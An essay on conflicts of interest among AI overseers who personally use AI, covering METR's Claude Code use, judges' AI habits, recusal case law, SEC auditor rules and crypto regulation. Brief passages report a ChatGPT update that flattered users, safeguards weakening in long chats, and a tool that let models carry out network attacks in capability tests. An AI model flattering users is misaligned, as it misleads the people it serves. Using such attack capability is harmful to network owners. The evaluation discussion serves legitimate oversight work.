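# Recusal and conflicts of interest among people who oversee AI they personally use

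## Conflicts of interest and the people who oversee AI

A conflict of interest arises when someone with a duty to judge impartially also stands to gain or lose from the judgment. Law, medicine and accounting have rules for such cases, including recusal, which means stepping aside from the decision. AI raises an unusual version of the problem because many people who oversee AI systems also rely on them to write code, search documents and draft reports. If they find against a system, they could lose a tool they use every day. Overseers include everyone whose judgment helps decide whether an AI system is acceptable, such as evaluators who test a system and report how it behaves, red-teamers who try to make it fail, auditors, regulators, judges, and safety staff inside AI companies.

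METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, is a well-documented case of an overseer using a product made by a company it assesses. In January 2026, seven of its technical staff produced 5,305 transcripts with Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing and running code on a user's instructions. The pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* began the next month, and Anthropic was one of the four participating companies.

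A researcher at METR used the transcripts to estimate how much time the tool had saved. One OpenAI model summarized the long transcripts, and a second estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful output without AI. The researcher then divided that figure by the time the staff member had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person and the day.

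The researcher calls these figures a soft upper bound on the real gain because people do things with AI that they would otherwise have skipped. For one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated hours in a sample of eight finished pieces of code. People also choose tasks where they expect AI to help, and they specialize, so they would have been faster than the generic engineer even without AI. The model's time estimates also tended to be high, exceeding the human estimate in most of the 34 cases where one was available. Several staff members estimated their own savings for a few days, and all their estimates were below the calculated values. Coding is also only part of the job. Someone who spends four hours coding at a speedup factor of 4 and four hours in meetings at a factor of 1 gets (4 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 8, or 2.5 times as much done over the day.

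Even heavily discounted, these numbers represent a lot of working time. The transcripts are anonymous, so an outsider cannot tell whether any of the seven went on to assess Anthropic. METR's assessments of the company have been mixed. In March, METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. This is some evidence that users can criticize what they use, but people with no attachment to the tool might have been harsher or examined different issues.

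### What counts as a conflict

The standard definition of a conflict of interest goes back to the political theorist Dennis Thompson, whose *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993) set it out for medicine. He distinguished a primary interest, the duty that a role exists to serve, from secondary interests, which are anything else that could influence how a person serves it. A doctor's primary interest is the patient's welfare, and the usual secondary interest is money. A conflict exists where judgment about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one, in the wording that *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes.

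In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009), an Institute of Medicine committee adjusted the definition to refer to circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. Under this definition, a conflict exists before anyone makes a decision, and it remains even if the decision turns out to be sound. An evaluator's primary interest is an accurate account of what a system can do and how it behaves. Wanting to keep a tool that saves three hours a day is a legitimate secondary interest, and it becomes objectionable only if it outweighs the primary one.

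Saying that someone has a conflict of interest describes their situation and does not accuse them of wrongdoing. People tend to hear an accusation anyway, and the committee answers their two usual replies.

When someone with a conflict of interest says "I would never let that affect me," others have no reliable way to check whether this is true. A serious inquiry into the person's motives would also be slow and intrusive. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, adds that decision makers do not always know their own motives.

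The other reply, that readers should judge the work and ignore the interests of whoever did it, is good only if readers can judge the work. Often they can't, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. This problem is severe in AI evaluation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible readings. The headline estimate was that models were improving about twice as fast as before, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Readers cannot rerun that analysis without the missing evidence, but they can reasonably ask who made the choices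 and what those people stood to lose.

Many policies also distinguish actual, potential and apparent conflicts. The OECD (2003), an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies, defines all three in its guidelines for public officials:

- An actual conflict exists when an official has private interests that could improperly influence their present duties. It need not have influenced them.
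- A potential conflict exists when the official's private interests would clash with duties that they may take on later.
- An apparent conflict exists when private interests look as though they could influence the official, but in fact could not.

An engineer who uses Claude Code every day has an actual conflict of interest, in the OECD's sense, if her employer assigns her to a review of Claude and her reliance on the tool could improperly influence her. Before the assignment, the conflict was potential. If a newspaper wrongly reports that she owns Anthropic shares, that conflict is only apparent. The OECD says explicitly that private interests need not be financial, so personal use can qualify if it could reasonably be thought likely to affect the work.

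Thompson and the Institute of Medicine committee would drop the "apparent" category because it makes people think a conflict is real only once someone has given in to it, which is misconduct. They also worry that a loose notion of appearance lets uninformed suspicion count as a charge. By contrast, the Association for Information Systems, a scholarly society, locates an actual conflict in the mind of the conflicted person and a perceived one in the mind of the observer, and accepts that both are therefore hard to measure (AIS, 2026). The committee's approach is more workable for AI oversight because an institution can find out how many hours someone spends with a model much more easily than how those hours affected their judgment.

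### Disclosure, recusal, divestment and waiver

Disclosure means telling an institution or the public about a secondary interest while continuing to take part. The OECD warns that declaring an interest does not by itself resolve the conflict; someone still has to decide what to do about it.

Recusal means withdrawing from all or part of a particular decision. An official might abstain from a vote, leave the room for the discussion, or stop receiving the relevant papers. The OECD recommends recusal for conflicts that seldom recur and suggests a change of duties for those that recur often. Conflicts from personal use of AI are awkward to handle through recusal because they tend to recur, and an evaluator who withdrew from everything involving the model she works with might have little left to evaluate.

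Divestment means giving up the interest itself, typically by selling shares. For a user, the equivalent would be closing the account and switching tools, which ends access immediately but not the habits built around the old tool.

A waiver formally permits someone to take part in a matter despite a conflict of interest that would normally bar them. According to the US government guidance *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*, agencies generally consider a waiver only when no exemption applies and neither recusal nor divestment is reasonable, for example because no other employee can readily take over the work.

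American federal rules use all four, but they developed to address financial conflicts. The Office of Government Ethics' *Remedies for Resolving Conflicts of Interest* (1992) concerns an employee who owns stock in a company that the employee's work affects. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* explains that the main criminal statute bars officials from working "personally and substantially" on a matter in which they have a financial interest. Being fond of a chatbot is not a financial interest in the ordinary sense, so the strictest American rule probably does not cover most personal use. The Institute of Medicine committee gives the usual reason for concentrating on money, which is that financial interests are easier to count than other interests, though no more corrupting.

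### What an overseer stands to lose

Thompson and the committee grade conflicts of interest by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is valuable, when the relationship is long and close, and when the person has wide discretion. Harm is greater when more people depend on the decision and when nobody independent reviews it. A useful way to apply this to AI is to ask what an overseer would personally lose if a system they use were restricted, withdrawn or made worse. This potential loss, the overseer's "use stake", varies enormously.

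**Ordinary paid use.** Someone who pays the public price for a chatbot and asks it a few questions a week would lose very little by switching to another. The company gives them nothing it does not give every other customer.

The METR transcripts show how much heavier use can be. The lightest of the seven users averaged 1.3 hours a day with Claude Code on 11 active days in the month, or about 14 hours in total. The heaviest averaged 11.3 hours on 26 days, or about 290 hours. He often had ten or more terminal windows open and wrote detailed plans so that agents could run for hours without him. If Claude Code disappeared, he would lose his way of working and, for a while, a good part of his output. Rival coding agents would make up some of the difference, so his stake is the gap between Claude Code and the next best tool, plus the trouble of switching. That gap is much smaller than a factor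 of 11, but it isn't zero.

Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses free tokens from them. Reasonable people could disagree about whether using the assessed company's product for several hours a day amounts to operational dependence.

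**Privileged access.** Some overseers get free, early or deeper access that the public cannot buy. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. After an adverse report, these evaluators could lose their access, and with it the chance to do work that few other people can do. The company under assessment controls this benefit and can withdraw it from a particular person or organization, which a heavy user who pays for the product rarely has to worry about. Government testers who see models before release, as under the US framework of June 2026, also have early access, but they get it through their government role. For them, the risk is that a company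 becomes less forthcoming with the agency.

A person who confides in a chatbot or enjoys its company could lose something that a rival product would not replace. A restriction that leaves every useful function in place might still change the way of talking they were attached to. This emotional attachment is the hardest stake to value, and people may be reluctant to declare it.

If a bad finding lowers a company's value, everyone who owns its shares loses a calculable amount of money, in proportion to their holding. Evaluators already have rules on this. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the organization, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, to recuse anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. The published norms on conflicts cover money and the misrepresentation of results but do not mention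 personal use of the models.

Past or future employment can create a conflict of interest. An overseer who hopes to work at an AI company could lose a job offer by making a decision the company dislikes. The OECD notes that negotiating for a new job while still in office is widely regarded as a conflict. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Ethics and Financial Conflicts of Interest* describes a US law that requires senior officials in such talks to recuse themselves where there is a conflict or the appearance of one. An overseer who used to work at an AI company may have to disappoint former colleagues, and has sometimes received money from the company. The Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government* mentions recusal rules for officials who received an "extraordinary payment" from a party before they joined the government.

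Close relationships can create a conflict of interest, because a harsh report can lose its author friends or lose those friends money. AIS includes family members, close friends, former doctoral supervisors and co-authors from the past five years among its warning signs for journal reviewers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors. METR is not a financial auditor, and the comparison assumes that a young field can find enough qualified people without such ties. But the ties are real, and METR deserves some credit for disclosing them.

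Overseers often have several of these stakes at once. An evaluator embedded at a company may use its tools all day, have access that outsiders lack, eat lunch with its engineers and wonder about working there. A conflict-of-interest policy that covers only shares would miss all of these.

### How much overseers use AI

Judges count as overseers of AI because they hear lawsuits over AI products. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 replies. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work.

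| Most frequent use of any AI tool in judicial work | Share of responding judges |
|---|---|
| Daily or weekly | 22.4% |
| Monthly | 19.6% |
| Rarely | 19.6% |
| Never | 38.4% |

Judges' most common use of AI was legal research, at 30%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Their staff use AI for the same purposes, and 39.8% of responses included legal research. Judges preferred specialist legal products to general ones such as ChatGPT or Claude. This weakens the link between a judge's working habits and any given AI developer, although a legal product can run on a general-purpose model whose name the judge never sees.

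Judges' use of AI outside work may matter more for conflicts of interest than their use on the job. About 38% of the judges used AI daily or weekly in their private lives, well above the figure for their judicial work, and those who used it at home were more likely to use it at work. A judge whose chambers ban AI can still have a stake in it through personal use. Only 20.4% of judges formally prohibit AI in chambers, and about one in four has no official policy.

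Fewer than a quarter of the judges surveyed replied, and those with strong views about AI may have been more or less willing to reply. Only six replies came from appeals judges, whose rulings bind the courts below them. Still, the survey is a better guide than a report by the National Center for State Courts in which every participating judge used generative AI. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* makes clear that the center had picked those judges as early adopters.

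Together, the survey and the METR transcripts suggest that overseers vary widely in how much they depend on AI. Most of the judges who replied could give up AI at work tomorrow with little trouble, but at least some professional evaluators could not. Neither group is a good proxy for regulators' staff or legislators, who work with different tools under different security rules. Frequency of use alone is also a crude measure of dependence, since a judge who runs one search a day and an engineer who runs ten agents at once are both daily users.

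### Five positions

People who agree on these facts still disagree about what to do. Some hold that ordinary use is not a conflict, because a product available to everyone on the same terms gives nobody a special reason to protect it. Others go further and argue that overseers need to use AI, since people who don't know a system from experience will judge it badly. Those who take a stricter view say that heavy users, like shareholders, should stay out of decisions about the systems they depend on. Supporters of disclosure would let heavy users take part if they declare their use and their other interests. Still others argue that reform should start with how oversight bodies get their money, access and tools, because this creates a larger dependence that rules for individuals don't address.

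## The case that ordinary use is no conflict

Overseers have long been customers of the companies they oversee. Judges hear cases about the company that supplies their electricity, and auditors keep accounts at banks they audit. American law permits most of this, and people who think ordinary AI use is no conflict want overseers of AI to be allowed the same.

Defenders of this view argue that an interest matters when it gives one overseer a reason to decide differently from the others who could do the job. Someone who pays the public price for a chatbot has the same interest as every other customer, and her replacement would probably be a customer too. Her stake is also small and uncertain. She would lose the tool only if she found a serious fault, the finding led to a restriction instead of a repair, and the restriction covered the version she uses. Even then, the loss would matter little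 unless rival products were noticeably worse. She also has good reason to look for faults, because some of them could hurt her.

### Judges who pay utility bills

In 1974 the Virginia Electric and Power Company (VEPCO) sued a shipbuilder for $152 million over pump supports the shipbuilder had made for a nuclear power station. VEPCO had already recovered some of its extra fuel costs from customers through a surcharge. The trial judge, D. Dortch Warriner, was a customer, and he told the lawyers that this might be a problem because he might get some of his money back if VEPCO won.

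An accounting firm used Warriner's bills to estimate his possible refund at $70 to $100. He would receive it only if VEPCO won and collected the full amount and the state regulator then ordered the company to return the fuel costs to its customers. Payment might take as long as 40 years.

Nobody suggested that Warriner was biased. He first decided to stay on the case, then changed his mind while writing up his reasons. He also disqualified every other federal judge living in Virginia, in a case that had already generated 195,000 documents. He disliked his own conclusion and complained that such a standard would force judges "to engage in musical chairs".

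In *In re Virginia Electric and Power Company* (1976), an appeals court cancelled a judge's recusal and told him to reconsider. Judge Craven based the decision on a distinction that also appears in the federal recusal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 455. A judge must step aside if they have a "financial interest" in a party or in the subject of the dispute, which Congress defined as ownership of a legal or equitable interest, "however small". A single share is enough. In *Cement Antitrust Litigation*, for example, Judge Muecke recused himself because his wife owned stock in a party. Any other interest requires recusal only if it "could be substantially affected by the outcome", so its size matters.

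Craven compared Warriner to someone who hopes to inherit from a living relative. In property law that person owns nothing yet, because the relative can still spend the money or leave it to somebody else. Warriner therefore had no financial interest. His hope of a refund did count as an "other interest", so Craven asked how large and how remote it was. Craven accepted that $70 to $100 in cash would not be trivial, but thought the chance of getting it was worth so little that a reasonable man would prefer "a $2 ticket at Churchill Downs". He also thought that a chance to benefit "on an equal basis with all other customers" was less suspect than ownership. The law did not require Warriner to withdraw, though he still could if he believed something would cloud his judgment.

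A similar problem came up in New Mexico, where several plaintiffs accused gas producers of fixing prices. One lawsuit was on behalf of residential customers in a region where all the district's federal judges lived. Judge Howard Bratton could opt out of that group and give up any refund, but a victory for the plaintiffs might still lower his gas bill. He recused himself, even though all the parties agreed he would be impartial, because parties cannot waive this kind of disqualification.

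The appeals court reversed the judge. According to *In Re New Mexico Natural Gas Antitrust Litigation* (Logan, 1980), one group of lawyers estimated his savings at about $12 a year and another at about $31, while a third thought the amount too speculative to estimate. Even $31 was small, and the state regulator might prevent customers from receiving it.

Logan then gave two reasons for treating a benefit shared with the public differently from a private one. The first was that disqualifying a judge over a shared benefit does less for public confidence, because people believe that such a benefit affects the judge differently psychologically. He offered no evidence for this, and a judge who saves $31 on gas saves the same amount whether or not the neighbors do too. His second, practical reason is much stronger. An antitrust suit against a major oil company could change the price of gasoline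 for every judge in the country, and if that disqualified them, nobody could hear the case.

Under Advisory Opinion No. 78 in the Committee on Codes of Conduct's *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2009), being a utility customer or taxpayer does not in itself disqualify a judge, but a judge must withdraw if the outcome could substantially affect what they pay. The committee also allows a judge with a military pension to hear a case against the military, unless the outcome could substantially affect the amount of the pension or the right to receive it.

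These authorities give a judge who uses AI lightly a good argument against recusal. Suppose a judge runs a few searches a month on an ordinary subscription and then hears a copyright suit against the developer. If the developer loses, it might raise its prices or remove a feature. That harm is about as remote as Warriner's refund, and the judge shares the risk with every other subscriber.

The situation would be different if the users themselves were suing. In *New Orleans Public Service Inc v. United Gas Pipe Line Company*, four appeals judges thought they might belong to a group that was claiming to be a party, because they paid utility bills directly. They asked an ethics committee for advice. The committee noted that no court had yet certified the group and that the rehearing would not settle whether the group existed. A judge with a chatbot account could face the same question in a consumer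 class action against an AI company, and would have to find out whether the proposed class included her.

### Auditors who buy from their clients

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has had to be more precise, because auditors of large companies can hardly avoid buying from their clients. Under its *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an accountant is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the accountant could not be objective and impartial. Auditors may not have direct business relationships with the companies they audit, but this ban does not cover an auditor who is "a consumer in the ordinary course of business".

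Some dealings have further limits. The ones below apply to the individuals closest to an audit and to their immediate families.

| Dealing with the audited company | When the SEC allows it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary purchases | When the auditor buys as a consumer in the ordinary course of business |
| Bank account | When deposit insurance covers the whole balance |
| Credit card or other consumer debt | When the auditor keeps the balance at $10,000 or less by paying on time |
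| Mortgage on a main home | When the loan is on the lender's normal terms and predates the person's connection to the audit |
| Insurance policy | When the policy predates that connection and the insurer is unlikely to fail |
| Shares | Not allowed, though someone who inherits them has up to 30 days to sell |

The SEC explained the debt limit in *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020), when it extended an older exception for credit cards to other consumer loans, such as installment plans for phones. It reasoned that a limited amount of the debt people routinely take on for personal consumption would not usually impair an auditor's judgment. Several commenters wanted to raise the limit to $20,000 or $25,000. The SEC refused because it considered $10,000 still a lot of money for an individual and thought an auditor who owed a client more than that might not be objective.

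An AI oversight body could copy this method by exempting everyday purchases and setting a threshold where the amount at stake starts to matter to the person. People can dispute the exact figure, as the commenters did, but a threshold is easier to apply than a general inquiry into how someone feels about a product.

The table also shows that timing matters. An auditor may keep a mortgage from before the audit but may not take out a new one with the client. The SEC gave a similar reason for its student loan exception, saying that borrowing from a client while auditing it poses a higher risk and looks worse. By the same logic, an evaluator who has had a personal subscription for two years is in a better position than one who receives an account after the company learns of her assignment. The comparison with a mortgage is limited, however, because a lender generally has to honor the terms of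 an existing loan, whereas an AI company can change its usage limits, prices or model at short notice.

According to the SEC staff's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017), the nature and frequency of gifts and entertainment may reveal a personal relationship close enough to impair independence. The staff also quote a 1989 letter in which the Commission warned that a profit-sharing venture creates a "unity of interest" between auditor and client. Such a venture impairs the auditor's independence even if the audit was objective. Similarly, an evaluator who sold a testing product jointly with an AI company would probably not count as an ordinary customer.

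The auditor rule has a more basic limitation as a precedent for AI. Someone who audits a phone company checks its accounts, not the quality of its phones, whereas an AI evaluator gives an opinion on the product she uses. Her experience as a customer and any wish to keep the product therefore bear directly on that opinion. The utility cases have the same weakness, although the New Mexico case comes closer because the lawsuit concerned the price of the gas that Bratton bought. None of these authorities involved a customer deciding whether a supplier's product was safe enough to sell.

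### Decisions that apply to everyone

Government officials have personal interests in many of the rules they write. The criminal conflict statute allows exemptions for interests that the Office of Government Ethics considers "too remote or inconsequential" to justify disqualification. The office has used this power to exempt, in certain circumstances, interests in federal pay, Social Security and veterans' benefits. Without such exemptions, few officials could work on federal pay.

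Other exemptions depend on the type of decision. A matter "of general applicability" affects a whole class of people or organizations and has no specific parties. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* gives the example of an official who will receive a pension from the State of New York. She may work on a rule that makes states spend more on the Food Stamp program. Without a waiver, she may not work on New York's own application for federal funding if the result would affect the state's ability or willingness to pay her pension. A similar exemption for officials who own mutual funds also covers matters of general applicability.

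These exemptions concern financial interests, so they apply to AI use only by analogy. By that analogy, an official who relies on Claude could help write testing requirements for all advanced models, since the requirements would also apply to the products she might switch to. Her reliance on Claude would be a bigger concern if she were deciding whether Anthropic's newest model had passed the tests, because that decision would be about a specific party.

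The distinction is less reliable when an industry is small. A rule for all 50 states is unlikely to be aimed at New York alone. But only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and a rule that applies to all of them could affect one much more than the others, for instance if only one sells a product that runs for hours without supervision. Someone who depends on that product would have a reason to oppose the rule, even though it doesn't name any company.

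### When everyone has the same interest

Sometimes every available judge has the same conflict, and their interest is too substantial for the exceptions for small or remote interests to apply. Courts then apply the rule of necessity, which allows one of those judges to decide the case.

The leading American case is *United States v. Will* (1980). Federal judges sued the government because Congress had blocked or reduced their cost-of-living raises in four successive years. Every federal judge, including the Supreme Court justices, had a stake in judicial pay. The Court heard the case anyway and held that the recusal statute had not abolished the rule of necessity. If it had, no court could have heard the suit. The justices ruled in the judges' favor for two of the four years.

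If every competent evaluator came to depend on AI, the same reasoning would let them keep evaluating it. Dependence is spreading, and a rule that disqualified all users could eventually leave oversight to people who know little about the technology.

The rule of necessity assumes that the judges are conflicted and lets them sit only because nobody else can decide the case, so it doesn't help to show that ordinary use is no conflict. The rule would also often not apply, because many of the surveyed federal judges had never used AI at work and could hear the case instead. In the VEPCO case, judges from other states could have taken over, but Craven let Warriner stay because his interest was tiny and replacing him would have wasted a great deal of work.

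An AI oversight body could usually more easily assign someone who relies on a different company's model. That person has less to lose from a finding against the system under review. She might gain a little if a competitor of her own supplier ran into trouble, but most users would hardly notice the benefit. Necessity would become a serious argument only if one company's product were so far ahead that all the qualified people used it, or if the decision affected every major model.

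### Whether a non-financial interest can be a conflict

The loss of a familiar tool is harder to value in dollars than a refund, a debt or a pension, and some specialists would not call this kind of interest a conflict.

Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy, who study bias in health research, made the best-known case for this view in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016). All researchers have beliefs, training and personal experience that affect how they see a question, and they can't remove these influences by recusing themselves or selling an asset. Bero and Grundy argue that treating all such interests as conflicts makes the concept less clear and draws attention away from commercial payments, which have a well-documented association with biased research. It could also become a pretext for excluding people because of who they are. For example, a patient would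 be "conflicted" about research on their own disease, and a doctor who had spent her career treating it might be too.

Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth argue in reply, in *Dangers of neglecting non-financial conflicts of interest in health and medicine* (2018), that financial and non-financial conflicts have no meaningful conceptual distinction and few practical differences, so institutions should consider both carefully. The two kinds of interest are also often hard to separate. A scientist who defends a theory may be protecting her reputation, which helps her win grants.

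An overseer's stake in an AI tool she uses is partly a point of view and partly a financial interest. The belief that coding agents are useful is the kind of opinion Bero and Grundy want to protect, and an oversight body that excluded everyone who held it would select for skeptics. Free credits from the company under review are worth money, so they would be a concern even under a definition limited to financial interests. The time a tool saves falls somewhere in between. Nobody pays the user for it directly, but her working hours are worth money, and she can give up the tool, unlike her education. Heavy reliance on a product therefore looks more like a commercial tie than a point of view.

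American recusal law doesn't settle the question in users' favor either. The phrase "any other interest" is not limited to money. The utility cases involved only money, so the courts had no reason to decide how to treat a judge who stood to lose something else.

### Where AI use stops being ordinary

The view that ordinary use is no conflict is convincing for people who pay the public price, use AI lightly and could easily switch. Most of the judges in the survey probably fit this description. The same authorities also help to identify overseers who do not.

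Craven excused a customer who would benefit equally with all the others, and the SEC's exceptions for mortgages and car loans require the lender's normal terms. But an evaluator who receives free credits or early access for her own work has something the public does not. The Committee on Codes of Conduct quotes federal court gift regulations that count even a discount as a gift, and METR's free tokens would meet that definition. With some exceptions, court employees may not accept gifts from people who do business with the court or want something from it.

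METR is not a court, and evaluators need some access to a model to test it. The tokens they spend on tests serve the public. If staff can also use free tokens for their other work, they have a personal reason to want the arrangement to continue. An evaluator could separate the two uses by using free access only for tests and paying the normal price for everything else.

Bratton stood to save at most $31 a year, but a heavy user of an AI tool can have more at stake. If the next-best tool had been only 5% slower, METR's heaviest user of Claude Code would have needed about 15 hours on top of his 290 for the month, and the lightest user, at 14 hours, would have needed about 45 extra minutes. The 5% is illustrative, since nobody measured how much slower a rival tool would have been. Still, it makes little sense to treat all users alike when the lightest user's loss is comparable to a slightly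 higher gas bill and the heaviest user's is two working days a month, which most people would notice.

**Loss of access.** The lawsuits in the utility cases could change the judge's electricity bill slightly, but they didn't threaten to cut off his power. The cases therefore don't show that a judge has no conflict when access is at stake, even though people depend on electricity, usually from a single supplier, much more than anyone depends on a chatbot. An adverse finding about an AI model can delay its release or lead to its withdrawal, which is a larger loss for someone who relies on it. Competition among AI companies limits that loss, so it supports the no-conflict view better than the utility cases do. But this argument doesn't cover someone who has built years of work around one company's tools, or who has access to an internal model with no public equivalent.

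Warriner's refund depended on a state regulator that he had no power over. Many outside evaluators are in a similar position, because they write a report and someone else decides what to do about it. A safety employee who can block a release has much more control over whether she and her colleagues get to use the new model. Fewer things would have to happen before she lost access, so she can't argue that her interest is too remote to be a conflict.

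The advice on pensions suggests how to treat people whose income depends on AI. A judge who relies on a military pension for life may still hear cases against the military, provided they do not threaten the pension. Similarly, a freelance tester who can meet her deadlines only with a particular coding agent could reasonably assess how its developer handles customer data. She should be more cautious about a review that might lead to the agent's withdrawal, because she could lose contracts as well as a convenient tool.

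A losing party can also appeal a judge's decision, a safeguard that AI evaluators often lack. The higher court can examine the record for itself, as Craven's court did when it overruled Warriner.

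## The case that overseers need to use AI

Some people want heavy users of AI to oversee it despite their personal stake, because they think people learn what a system can do mainly by using it. An overseer who rarely uses AI has little to lose from a harsh finding but may lack the experience to recognize serious problems.

People who think overseers need to use AI argue that a model can fail a test even when it is capable of the task, because the tester worded the request badly, set the time limit too low or left out a tool the model needed. Someone who uses AI every day is more likely to suspect this and try again, while a novice may conclude that the task is beyond the model. If the test is whether a model could help with a cyberattack, the novice's mistake makes the model look safer than it is. An incompetent evaluator with no conflict of interest can therefore benefit a company in the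 same way as a biased one.

### Getting the best out of a model

Capability elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's abilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, has a guide for outside evaluators called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide treats elicitation as an experiment and warns that evaluators who do it badly can greatly misjudge a model.

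An evaluator starts by trying two to five questions by hand and reading the answers. She may find that the model misunderstood the instructions, or that it answered correctly in a format the scoring program rejected. She then rewrites the instructions, changes settings such as how long the model reasons, and runs the model on a larger set of practice questions, recording each change and its effect. Finally, she tests the finished setup on questions she has set aside. If she had practiced on those questions, she might have chosen wording that happened to suit them and overestimated the model. As a starting point, the network suggests 70–80% of the questions for practice and 20–30% for the final test.

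In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*, Brian Singer, Keane Lucas and colleagues (2025) showed how much elicitation can change a finding. They built ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers each and asked AI models to break in and spread from one machine to another. The models could not carry out these attacks with the best existing prompting methods. The researchers then wrote Incalmo, a program that turns a model's general orders, such as to scan a network, into detailed commands. Models using Incalmo achieved at least some of the attacker's goals in nine of the ten networks.

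Incalmo does part of the work, so the second result shows what the models can do with a good tool. But attackers can write tools too, and an evaluator who stopped after the first round would have reported that these models couldn't attack a network.

This is good evidence that evaluators need skill, but weaker evidence that they need to use AI in their own work. The researchers needed to know how attacks on networks work and where models get stuck, and someone can use a chatbot all day without learning either. Elicitation can also depend on money. The network points evaluators to research by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers give them a larger budget.

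Some faults show up only when people spend a lot of time with a system. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, and it withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's explanation, reports that automated tests had looked good and that people in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released the update.

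Those testers noticed something the automated tests had missed, which supports the case for hands-on experience. But the trial users also had hands-on experience, and they seemed to enjoy the flattery.

OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. An evaluator who asks one question at a time would miss this fault, but someone who talks to the chatbot every evening might notice it. An oversight body could also look for it by assigning a tester to hold long conversations.

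### Regulators who own cryptocurrency

US financial regulators have had a similar argument about cryptocurrency. Staff who own some may understand it better, but they could also gain or lose money from the rules they write.

Federal employees may generally own a small amount of stock in a company that their work affects. When they work on a rule for a whole industry, for instance, an exemption lets them own up to $25,000 of stock in any one affected company. In July 2022 the Office of Government Ethics advised agencies that the exemptions for publicly traded securities did not apply to cryptocurrencies or to stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. An employee who owned any amount of either could not work on a matter they knew could directly and predictably affect its value. Someone with $100 in a stablecoin would have to sell it before helping to write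 rules for stablecoins.

In 2023, the office issued further guidance that employees who own digital assets "will often have a disqualifying financial interest" in a matter that would set new requirements for all such assets (quoted by the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center, 2026). An official with bitcoin often can't work on a rule for all cryptocurrencies, even though an official with a New York pension can work on a rule for all the states.

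Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, objected that staff need to use the technology to understand it. Industry groups agreed. The Digital Chamber, a trade association, told the ethics office that small holdings would help federal workers understand and regulate the industry (CryptoSlate, *Digital Chamber urges US government to allow small crypto holdings for employees*). It wanted a small allowance "limited to a threshold that poses no risk of conflict of interest" (Haqshanas, *The Digital Chamber Asks US to Let Federal Workers Own Crypto*). Dan Spuller of the Blockchain Association, another industry group, complained in an article carried by CryptoNewz (2025) that an SEC lawyer could own mutual funds while reviewing securities cases but could not hold even $100 in stablecoins.

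Several of these accounts overstate the restriction. CryptoSlate and Haqshanas describe it as a ban on owning cryptocurrency, and Spuller wrote as though experts had to sell everything before entering government. The ethics office's advice lets employees keep their tokens if they stay out of work that could affect those holdings, although an agency can add stricter rules. But that exception isn't much help to a specialist whose whole job is regulating cryptocurrency. The trade groups also have an interest in the matter, since their members would probably prefer regulators who like the product.

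In January 2025 President Trump created a working group, whose members included the Treasury secretary and the SEC chairman, to propose policies that would support the digital asset industry's growth. In the White House's *Strengthening American Leadership in Digital Financial Technology* (2025), the group recommended that banking regulators make sure their examiners are "adequately educated on issues related to digital assets". It also wanted supervisors to consider whether examiners needed more training, tools and other resources. An agency can provide all of these without any of its staff owning tokens.

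The restriction still appeared to be in force in 2026. The Campaign Legal Center relied on the 2023 guidance in a complaint to ethics officials that January. A new exemption from the criminal conflict statute would require a regulation, and the Office of Government Ethics' *Public Participation Opportunities*, which tracks the office's rulemaking, listed none for digital assets in its entries through late July.

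Peirce's side has a good point about small holdings. Someone who has sent a payment from a digital wallet, or nearly lost the password to one, knows things that a briefing may not convey. A person could learn these things from a $100 stablecoin balance with almost no financial stake, because she wouldn't expect the price to rise. She would learn little more about how payments work from owning $100,000 of bitcoin, but she would have a strong reason to care about its price.

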